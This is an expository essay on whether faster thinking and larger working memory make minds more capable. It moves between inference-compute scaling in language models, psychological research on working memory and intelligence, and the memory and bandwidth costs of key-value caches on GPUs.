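Ten tries help a lot with a problem that the model solves one time in ten. They add little when the model nearly always succeeds, and almost nothing when it nearly always fails, as in the case of Vinge's dog (the bottom row of the table). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where extra compute helps most when a model is competent at a task but has not mastered it.

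Here *p* has to refer to one problem, because an average over many problems can mislead. A model that scores 50% on a test may solve every problem half the time, in which case ten tries would bring it close to 100%. If it always solves the same half and never the other, a million tries would leave it at 50%.

A correct answer among a thousand wrong ones is also of little use unless something can pick it out. The simplest method is a vote, which returns the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A vote over 101 tries will be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote will be right about 2% of the time, because it tends to select the answer the model gives most often.

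A program that checks answers can do better than a vote, because it can find a correct answer that the model rarely gives. But small errors in the checker become serious when correct answers are rare. Suppose the model is right once in 1,000 tries, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About ten of every eleven accepted answers will be wrong, and more tries will not change that ratio. Hariri and colleagues point to a worse problem with checkers that give a score. With more answers to choose from, the highest score is more likely to go to one that scores well only because of a fault in the scoring, so accuracy can fall as the number of tries grows.

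### How far accuracy rises

The widest recent test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times what such tests usually allow. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and were released between May 2025 and March 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, the limit was five million tokens, compared with a typical 64,000. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and a program summarised their earlier work whenever it grew too long.

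Scores on the exam, research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and two separate sets of hacking tests kept improving well beyond the usual token limits. Other tests showed weaker gains. With a large token allowance, newer models generally scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The extra tokens therefore helped models with better weights more. Similarly, the new logic solvers gained much more from a new computer than the old ones did.

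These results support the idea that speed can turn into quality, but the conditions were favourable. In half of the runs with the six models, and in all the hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. A hacker gets such feedback in practice, as does a programmer with good automatic tests, but a doctor deciding on a diagnosis usually does not. The mathematics test also had only 12 problems, so one more solution would raise the score by about eight percentage points.

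Repeated sampling can require a very large amount of compute while it is still helping. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more compute. The table shows how this could happen. If the remaining problems have success rates of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, each will need about ten times as many tries as the one before. With any realistic amount of compute, the score will then appear to stop rising.

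*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a levelling-off across models with public weights. On two easier mathematics tests, accuracy reached its ceiling at less than 10<sup>16</sup> operations per question, which a B200 could perform in five seconds at peak speed. On the harder 2025 AIME competition, accuracy rose more steeply with compute. The paper concludes that compute cannot compensate when a problem is too complex for the model.

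That conclusion is plausible, but these data support it only weakly. Each point on the paper's graph is a different model, so models that used more compute may also have been better in other ways. Scores on an easy test must level off anyway, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. Finding a real limit would require giving a single model more and more compute on problems it still fails.

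### One fast mind and many copies

Most of a large computer's power comes from having many processors. They can run a thousand copies of a model at once, which is different from running one copy a thousand times as fast.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the difference in what people now call Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a task consists of steps that must happen in order, and *n* workers can divide the rest among themselves perfectly, the task gets faster by a factor of

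1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a piece of research takes one AI 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go to steps that must be done in sequence. Ten copies can divide the other 90 hours and finish in 19, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies need 10.9 hours and a thousand need 10.09, but no number of copies can finish in less than 10. A single AI running ten times as fast would finish in 10 hours, so on this task a tenfold increase in speed helps as much as an unlimited supply of copies.

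The same limit applies to the fast AI if it has to wait for the outside world. If 10 of the 100 hours go to waiting for a laboratory result, even an infinitely fast mind will finish only ten times faster.

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group of slower ones. It could do each member's work in turn, and it would lose less time to communication. Groups of people often benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. A group of slower systems can't always match a fast one. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would save only a little.

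Some problems may consist almost entirely of steps that must happen in order. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) place mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequences of decisions in this group. To predict where billiard balls will be after a hundred collisions, for example, a program generally has to calculate the earlier collisions first. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast parallel solution, but nobody has proved it.

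Liu and colleagues argue that current AI designs, which are highly parallel, face fundamental limits on problems that require many dependent steps. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it produces the next token, however wide the layers are. A chain of thought adds more steps because each new token starts another pass that can build on the earlier ones, while taking a vote among a thousand immediate answers adds none. A chain of thought also gives the model a written memory, which is a separate benefit.

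*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two ways for a model to make several tries at problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, the model started afresh each time and a vote decided the final answer. In the other, it saw earlier tries and answered again. Starting afresh worked better for all three models tested. But each fresh try already contained a full chain of thought, so the experiment did not compare long reasoning with short reasoning. A model that rereads its own mistake may also repeat it. Voting suits this competition unusually well because every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

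On other tasks, the order of the work matters more. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among several attempts. This helped most on medical and expert questions that the model answers without tools, and least on tasks such as repairing software, where the model changes files and then has to work with the results.

Bostrom saw early that total computing power might grow faster than processor speed. In a postscript from 2000, he noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors, and he proposed measuring progress by how much computing power a given sum could buy. In 2004 Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. The fastest ones now reach about 6 billion, though they also do more work per cycle. Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a language model can produce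 a single answer. A developer with ten times the money can therefore run about ten times as many copies of a model, but usually at much less than ten times the speed, and Bostrom's original argument depends on speed.

### Mental speed in people

Quick people tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Psychologists measure simple reaction time by asking a person to press a key as soon as a light comes on. In a choice test, the person presses whichever of several keys matches the signal. In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants and found an average correlation of about −0.24 between intelligence and the time people took on tests of mental speed. The correlation is negative because more intelligent people tended to take less time.

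Many such studies test university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, which reduces the correlations. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford avoided this problem in 2001 by testing 900 people in Scotland, all about 56 years old. Intelligence scores had a correlation of −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with the time taken to choose among four keys, so reaction time was associated with about 10% and 24% of the variation in scores. The intelligence test had a time limit, so some of the association may exist because quick people got through more questions.

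A correlation also does not show that speed makes people intelligent. Both the simple and the choice test require a person to see a signal and move a finger, but the choice test, which also requires a decision, predicts intelligence better. The decision therefore seems to matter more than the speed of nerves and muscles. A person's slowest responses also tend to predict intelligence better than their fastest. Lapses of attention could explain this if they both slowed some responses and lowered intelligence test scores.

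In 2018, Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues gave people nicotine to try to increase their mental speed directly. It made some of their mental processing faster but did not raise their scores on an intelligence test. Both the experiment and the change in speed were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. No drug makes a person think ten times as fast, and natural differences in speed between healthy adults are far smaller than tenfold.

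In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse, trying to explain why reasoning declines with age, suggested that slow processing might worsen thinking as well as delay it. He argued that by the time a slow mind completes the later steps of a problem, it may have lost the results of the earlier ones. If he is right, speed helps people partly by making up for a memory that fades within seconds. A computer running at a tenth of its normal speed keeps everything it has stored, so it would take ten times as long to reach the same answer.

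## Working memory and intelligence in people

If Salthouse is right about slow thinkers, a larger working memory should help them keep their intermediate results. Many studies have found that people who can hold more in mind also reason better. Klaus Oberauer and other psychologists called research on this link "psychology's best hope to date to understand intelligence", a remark that Conway, Getz and colleagues quote at the start of *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*. The link would support the hardware claim much more strongly if good reasoners had more storage than if they made better use of the same storage. Psychologists have argued for more than thirty years about which explanation is right.

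### How psychologists measure working memory

Conway and colleagues illustrate working memory with the example of someone mixing a cocktail from a recipe they have just read while their spouse describes the day. The person has to remember the quantities and follow the conversation at the same time. Many tests of working memory are simplified versions of this task.

Digit span is one of the oldest memory tests. The experimenter reads out a list such as 4 7 1 9 3, one digit per second, and the person repeats it. The lists get longer until the person makes mistakes. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 2026) gave a version of this test to 50 people and found an average span of 6.88 digits, while every language model they tried could repeat twenty. In the backward version, the person repeats the list in reverse, here 3 9 1 7 4, and so has to rearrange the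 digits as well as store them. Backward span is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as forward span, according to a review by Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, 2023).

Complex span tests insert a second task between the items to be remembered. In counting span, each screen shows a mixture of red and blue circles and squares, and the person counts the blue squares aloud and remembers the total. After screens with five, three and seven blue squares, the person has to recall 5, 3, 7 in order. In reading span, people read several sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter found in 1980 that reading span correlated at 0.59 with scores on a verbal university entrance test, compared with 0.35 for memory of a plain list of words. Other researchers later replaced the sentences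 with arithmetic and still got better predictions than from the plain list, so reading skill can't be the whole explanation.

In an *n*-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters K, R, K, T, R, T, the third and sixth letters match. At each step, the person has to add the newest letter, drop the oldest and keep track of the order.

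### Seven items or four

The idea that people can hold about seven items in memory comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). Miller was more interested in what counts as an item, and he concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks and hardly depends on how much information each chunk contains. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information, and a word picked at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven digits could repeat only two or three such words. In an experiment Miller describes, people remembered about nine binary digits and about five words, although the five words contain more than five times as much information.

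Miller's colleague Sidney Smith tested on himself how far chunking could go. He trained himself to translate groups of binary digits into single numbers as he heard them, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. He could ordinarily remember 12 digits between 0 and 7. With groups of three, he therefore remembered 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40, though he never held more than about a dozen items at once.

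People also rehearse lists silently and group items without any training, which raises their scores. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected experiments that make this difficult, such as by flashing many items at once or having people repeat a word aloud while the list appears. The limit in these experiments is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan illustrates a chunk with the letters FBICBSIBMIRS, which are twelve items to most foreigners but four to an American who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. He excluded N-back because constant updating uses some of the capacity he wanted to measure.

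Later experiments by Cowan and Zhijian Chen, reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, fit this account. People who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a word pair they had learned beforehand. But the number also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Some researchers therefore doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex* explains, they think people spread a limited resource over any number of items and remember each less precisely as the number grows.

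### Working memory among other mental abilities

Psychologists who study differences between people commonly use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top. The middle level has a dozen or more broad abilities, including fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, processing speed and working memory. The lowest level has dozens of narrow abilities, and those under working memory include storing sounds, storing images and controlling attention. Recent versions treat learning new information and retrieving it fluently as two broad abilities separate from working memory.

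For his part of the model, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results to find out which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities for AI from this model. The model classifies abilities. It separates working memory from fluid intelligence because tests of the two do not measure exactly the same thing, but it does not explain why people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

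### How strong the link is

The usual test of fluid intelligence is a matrix puzzle. A person sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, works out how the patterns change along the rows and columns, and picks the missing one from several candidates.

Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, gave tests of reasoning and working memory to 2,144 people in four studies, and found a correlation between the two of 0.80 to 0.90. *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (Kaufman, 2014) describes one of the memory tests. A computer briefly showed three letters, such as H, N, C, and then the instruction "add 4", to which the answer is L, R, G.

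In 2005 *Psychological Bulletin* published an exchange about this figure. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined results from 86 samples and found a much lower correlation. Two groups of critics, one led by Michael Kane and the other by Oberauer, replied with higher estimates. The last column of the table shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of variation the two abilities have in common.

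| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal, four studies | 0.80 to 0.90 | 64 to 81% |
| Ackerman's team, 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane's team, 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer's team, reanalysis of Ackerman's data | 0.85 | 72% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between scores on single tests and what psychologists call latent factors. Suppose 60% of the variation in a test's scores comes from the ability of interest, 20% from skills that only this test needs, and 20% from luck. Suppose also that the same is true of a test of another ability, and that the two abilities have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between the two scores will be only

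0.80 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48

Researchers can estimate the effect of luck by giving similar tests twice. They correct for it by dividing the correlation by √(0.8 × 0.8), which raises it to 0.60. Ackerman's team had made this kind of correction, but it does not remove the effect of skills specific to each test. A latent factor is a statistical estimate of what several different tests of the same ability have in common. It mostly excludes those specific skills, so the correlation between two latent factors is closer to the true 0.80.

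Real data show the same pattern. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that in early studies, a single simple mental task typically shared only about 10% of its variation with an intelligence test. In a 2004 study by Kane and colleagues, individual complex span tests correlated with each other at 0.39 to 0.51, but the factor for the verbal tests and the factor for the spatial tests correlated at 0.84.

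Latent factors can also make a link look too strong if both sets of tests depend on something else. Hagemann and colleagues point out that Kyllonen and Christal measured reasoning partly with word problems about working hours, and working memory partly with sums such as 8/4. Anyone good at arithmetic would do well on both. Motivation could have a similar effect, since people who don't care about the result will do badly on every test.

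Later studies mostly fall between the extremes. In 2014 Gilles Gignac estimated that fluid intelligence and working memory share about 60% of their variation. The overlap also depends on time limits. Adam Chuderski found in 2013 that the two factors were practically identical when people had to rush through the reasoning tests, but that working memory explained less than half of the variation in reasoning when they had plenty of time. A correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 between the factors is therefore a fair estimate for ordinary testing conditions. In their reply to the critics, *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*, Beier and Ackerman maintained that the two are different, and even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unshared.

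### What good reasoners have more of

One explanation is that good reasoners have more slots in working memory. A person with five slots can keep one more rule or partial result in mind than a person with four, and some puzzles need five. In 2010 Keisuke Fukuda and colleagues found support for this by measuring separately how many objects people could hold in memory and how precisely they remembered them. Only the number of objects predicted fluid intelligence.

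The slot explanation does not easily account for results from tests that require almost no storage. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008), in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence*, included tasks in which people watch a changing grid and respond when, for instance, three words in a line rhyme. All the words stay visible. Scores on these tasks still predicted reasoning at least as well as scores on tests that combine storage with processing.

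Other researchers tried to test the slot explanation with the reasoning puzzles. They expected working memory to predict success best on the puzzles that need the most storage, but several teams found no such pattern. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) then simulated three models in which limited capacity causes reasoning failures. The simulations produced almost any pattern, depending on details such as the difficulty of the puzzles, so failing to find the expected one is not evidence against the slot explanation.

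A second explanation is that good reasoners control their attention better. They keep out distractions, which leaves more room in working memory for the task. In 2001 Andrew Conway, Cowan and Michael Bunting asked people to repeat what one voice said and ignore another, which spoke the listener's name. Of those with low complex span scores, 65% noticed their name, compared with 20% of those with high scores. People with better working memories were apparently better at ignoring the second voice.

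If control of attention is a general ability, people's scores on different tests of it should correlate. In 2019 Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues gave people a range of tasks that require them to resist a distraction or suppress a habitual response. The scores hardly correlated with one another or with working memory and reasoning, which correlated strongly with each other. Supporters of the attention account blame the tests, many of which subtract one reaction time from another and so leave mostly noise. In 2021 Christopher Draheim and colleagues reported much stronger correlations using tests designed to avoid this problem.

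Oberauer prefers an explanation based on binding, which means temporarily linking an item to a position or a role. To repeat 4 7 1 in order, a person has to remember that 7 was second as well as that it was on the list. Matrix puzzles also require a person to remember which shape belongs to which row. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019), Oberauer had people learn lists of words and then tested them on one position. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. Longer lists had damaged their memory of where the words belonged, but not their memory of the words themselves.

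Evidence from some people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new long-term memories, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In 2006 Ingrid Olson and colleagues found that such patients could remember either objects or places for eight seconds, but did poorly when they had to remember which object had been in which place. Patients with this kind of damage often have normal intelligence scores. Other researchers argue that the task exceeded what working memory can hold, so the healthy participants were already relying on long-term memory.

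The last explanation is that good reasoners are better at recall. Conway and colleagues argue that reasoning and reading need quick access to more than four items, so people must keep fetching some of them from long-term memory. Unsworth and Engle, in *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, concluded that simple and complex span tests largely measure the same processes. When a simple span list is too long for people to keep its first items in mind, they have to search for those items, and simple span then predicts reasoning about as well as complex span does. However, people with severe amnesia can do well on intelligence tests, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

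The explanations may all be partly right. In 2014 Unsworth and colleagues measured how many items people could hold in mind, how well they controlled their attention and how well they recalled things from long-term memory, all in the same people. Each ability helped to explain the link between working memory and fluid intelligence. In a brain, all of these abilities depend on living tissue, but adding memory to a machine would directly provide only more slots. Control of attention, binding and recall would have to come from the machine's program and training, though the program might need more hardware to do them well.

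### Whether working memory causes better reasoning

In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch reported a direct test of storage. People repeated six random digits aloud, which is close to most people's limit, while judging whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. They took longer to answer but could still reason, and Baddeley and Hitch described the disruption as "far from massive". Conway and colleagues also mention patients with a digit span of only two who managed a wide range of complex tasks fairly normally. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that people could not be reasoning with a simple store for lists. They proposed a central executive that directs attention, helped by two simpler stores, one for sounds and one for images.

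Hagemann and colleagues used this model to interfere with people's working memory during an intelligence test. Sixty students each solved 18 matrix puzzles while a metronome ticked once a second. One group repeatedly counted from one to four in time with it, to occupy the store for sounds. Another pressed four keys in clockwise order, to occupy the store for images. A third named digits in random order, which keeps the central executive busy because avoiding regular patterns takes effort. The fourth group ignored the metronome.

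Naming random digits was the only distraction that lowered scores on the matrix puzzles, and it accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. Another 60 students took working-memory tests with the same distractions, and there the effect was 40%. If the matrix puzzles measured little except working memory, the two effects should have been about equal. Both percentages are rough, because each group had only about 15 people. The experiment is also better evidence about attention than about storage, because naming random digits takes a lot of concentration, while counting to four takes very little storage.

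Storage does limit people on some tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) asked eleven people to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. Their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, when they could see a record of their earlier moves. But this task, unlike a matrix puzzle, consists mostly of remembering.

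### Attempts to train working memory

Lastingly increasing people's working memory would be a better test than distracting them. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported a study that seemed to have done this. Their volunteers practised a dual N-back task for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days. They followed a sequence of positions on a screen and a sequence of spoken letters at once, and had to notice when either matched the one *n* steps earlier, with *n* increasing as they improved. Their scores on a test of fluid intelligence rose more than those of people who did not train, and those who trained for more days gained more. The training accounted for 7% of the variation in the results, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation, or eight IQ points.

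That would be a remarkably large gain from a few hours of practice. But the volunteers' reading span did not improve, which is hard to explain if their working memory had grown. The comparison group did nothing between the two tests, so the trained group may have tried harder the second time because they expected to do better.

Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson dealt with this problem in 2012 by giving some of the comparison groups an N-back task that never got harder. After 20 days, the trained group was 44% better at N-back, but had gained no more than the others in complex span or fluid intelligence. A year later, Thomas Redick and colleagues compared N-back training with practice at finding objects in a cluttered picture. After 20 sessions, the N-back group's average score had fallen on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence.

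In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 studies of working-memory training. The table gives the average advantage, in standard deviations, of trained people over those who practised something else.

| Type of test | Advantage |
|---|---|
| The trained task or one very like it | about 0.8 |
| Other tests of working memory | about 0.3 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | less than 0.1 |

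Two reviews limited to N-back training were more favourable. Jacky Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi, estimated a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations in 2015, and Anna Soveri and colleagues estimated 0.16 in 2017. The smaller gain would equal about two and a half IQ points, and some of it may come from studies whose comparison groups did nothing.

These trials are good evidence that people can't become much more intelligent by practising memory tasks, but weaker evidence about what a larger working memory would do, because training may not have produced one. If the gain of 0.3 on other memory tests reflected a real increase in capacity, and the whole correlation of 0.72 found by Kane's team was due to working memory causing fluid intelligence, then fluid intelligence should have risen by about 0.3 × 0.72, or 0.2 standard deviations. The average gain in the large review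 was less than half of this, which counts against the claim that the whole correlation is causal. But if people had only learned tricks that also helped on similar tests, the trials did not test the effect of more capacity.

### When memory and intelligence come apart

In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, known as S.F., who raised his digit span from 7 to 79 with about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to turn groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span was about six. His memory for digits depended on this code and his knowledge of running, and he could not use either on anything else.

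Chess masters also use chunks to remember positions. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the same number of pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Later studies found that masters keep a slight advantage even with random positions, probably because familiar patterns sometimes turn up by chance. Masters recognise groups of pieces they have seen thousands of times, so their apparently large working memory is mostly long-term knowledge they can recall quickly.

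Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist and later a stage performer, is the best-known person with an exceptional memory. The psychologist Alexander Luria, who called him S., studied him for almost thirty years from the 1920s. S. could repeat lists of seventy words or numbers, forwards or backwards, and still knew some of them more than fifteen years later. He turned each item into a vivid image, and often placed these along a street he knew. Luria once gave him a table of numbers that began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6. S. memorised it number by number and did not notice the pattern. He also had trouble with poetry and abstract ideas because every word called up a distracting image.

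S. is an example of vast storage without matching insight, but he is only one person, and his feats were mostly of long-term memory. Luria's account relies more on observation than on standard intelligence tests. S. could reason about many everyday matters by picturing them, so his memory did not make him unintelligent, but it did not help him with problems that require ignoring most of the details.

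Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., had the opposite problem. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of his hippocampus from both sides of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of facts or events. He could repeat a short list of digits normally, but soon after something distracted him he forgot both the list and the test. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. A person can therefore do well on an intelligence test without storing anything new for more than a few minutes, as long as working memory and earlier knowledge remain. But an IQ test consists of short, separate problems, and Molaison could not learn a new profession or follow an argument over several days. He needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

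A chimpanzee named Ayumu, at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, seemed to show that an animal could have better working memory than people. In a test that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared at random positions on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu still got nearly 80% right, while the students fell to about 40%.

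Ayumu had practised for much longer than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people a comparable amount of practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result in 2010 with two students who overtook him. Ayumu's performance is still remarkable, and he could do the task at an age when few children could. But it doesn't show that chimpanzees have more working memory than people, because people could match him with practice alone.

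## What working memory is in a language model, and what it costs in hardware

Memory training has not reliably increased people's working memory, but anyone who runs a language model can buy more memory chips for it. We can therefore calculate the cost of holding each extra token and test whether models that hold more tokens perform better.

### The text and the cache

In a transformer, the text in the context window and the key-value cache that the model computes from it serve as working memory. The text takes up little space. Each token is one entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, so four bytes are enough to identify it, and 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, fit in half a megabyte. The cache is much larger because it holds keys and values for every token in every layer. These store what the model has computed about each token from the text before it.

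The machine does not revise these entries as it processes later words. In "The bank was covered in mud", the only earlier word that the entries for "bank" can reflect is "The", so the entries for "mud" and later words have to carry the information that this bank is probably beside a river.

A person holds about four chunks in working memory, loses them within seconds without rehearsal, and keeps replacing and regrouping them. An ordinary cache keeps every token, in order and without fading, usually until the conversation ends or the window is full. This helps explain why every language model that Wang and colleagues tested could repeat twenty digits. But a chunk can stand for a lot of knowledge, such as a whole chess opening, while a token is usually a word at most. A model can also fail to use something in its cache.

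### How large the cache is

Each layer carries out attention several times in parallel with different weights, and researchers call each of these parallel operations a head. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives a formula for the size of the cache:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the machine stores both a key and a value. The head size is the length of each of these lists.

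Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, each token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is about 80,000 times as much space as the token's text. A full window of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB, or about 43 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 140 of the 190 gigabytes on a B200, which leaves room for only one conversation of this length, or 18 of 8,192 tokens. Operators therefore need more memory or a model with a smaller cache to serve hundreds of users at once.

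Current models have very long windows, so the ordinary arrangement would need even more memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 40 layers. In the ordinary arrangement, with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, its cache would take 163,840 bytes per token, or 164 gigabytes for a million tokens. Its designers made the cache far smaller using several methods described below.

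Adding memory chips does not by itself lengthen a model's window. A model trained only on shorter texts usually does badly on longer ones, so developers also have to train it to handle the extra length.

### Why the processor waits for memory

For each token a language model writes, the chip has to read both the weights and the cache from memory again. Processing the prompt takes much less memory traffic per token, because the chip has all the prompt's tokens at once and can use each weight it fetches on thousands of them. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when processing the prompt. A GPU's fastest arithmetic units therefore "sit largely idle" while it generates text (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

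This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A GPU must read both the weights and the cache to produce each token. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU as having 288 gigabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Running Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt, it would read about 140 gigabytes per token, so it could produce at most 19,200 / 140, or 137, tokens a second. With a full window, it would read 183 gigabytes per token, and the limit would fall to 105 tokens a second.

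When a chip serves several users together, it can read the weights once for all of them, but each user has a separate cache, so long conversations take up memory and slow one another down. A Rubin has room for three full context windows beside the weights. It would then read 269 gigabytes at each step, which limits each user to 71 tokens a second.

A developer can also reduce how many weights the chip reads for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights but uses only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses only 16 billion per token. At one byte per weight, and ignoring the cache, a single Rubin's bandwidth would allow 1,200 tokens a second. The machine still has to hold all 552 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of two Rubins, because the next token may need different blocks.

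Real systems can fall well short of the limit. Chen measured three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user, on four kinds of GPU. In the main test, a cheap L4 reached about 81% of the theoretical speed and an H100 only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, but by those figures it was less than four times as fast. Some of the lost time was spent sending the chip small jobs one at a time. Recording the jobs once and replaying them together made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster.

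Better software on the cheap chip made a larger difference. The L4 took 62 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. Four-bit weights should have cut this to about a quarter, but one widely used program took 45 milliseconds and another took 17. The H100 took 12 milliseconds with 16-bit weights and replayed instructions. These results are for small models and come from one company's preprint. Large services lose less time in this way because they handle many users together.

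### How processors and memory have diverged

In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, expect the gap to keep widening.

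At the 16-bit precision common in AI work, however, the gap has narrowed slightly since then.

| GPU | Operations per second | Bandwidth, TB/s | Memory, GB | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.35 | 80 | 300 |
| B200 (2024) | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 | 190 | 250 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 19.2 | 288 | 210 |

The last column is the number of operations a chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The forecast looks better when you account for the move to shorter numbers. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin performs 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second on 4-bit numbers, or about 900 in the time it takes to read one such number. An H100 performs about 600 in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number.

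Manufacturers have raised bandwidth partly by putting more memory on each GPU. They stack thin memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor, which is called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An H100 has five stacks and a Rubin has eight. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and price per unit of bandwidth both rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary memory had become much cheaper since 2022, but the capacity of a single memory chip is growing more slowly. Its latest fourfold increase will have taken more than ten years, compared with three to six years for earlier ones.

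The delay before the first byte of a request arrives has not improved between GPU generations, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. More bandwidth does not shorten this delay, which matters most to anyone who wants a single answer as fast as possible.

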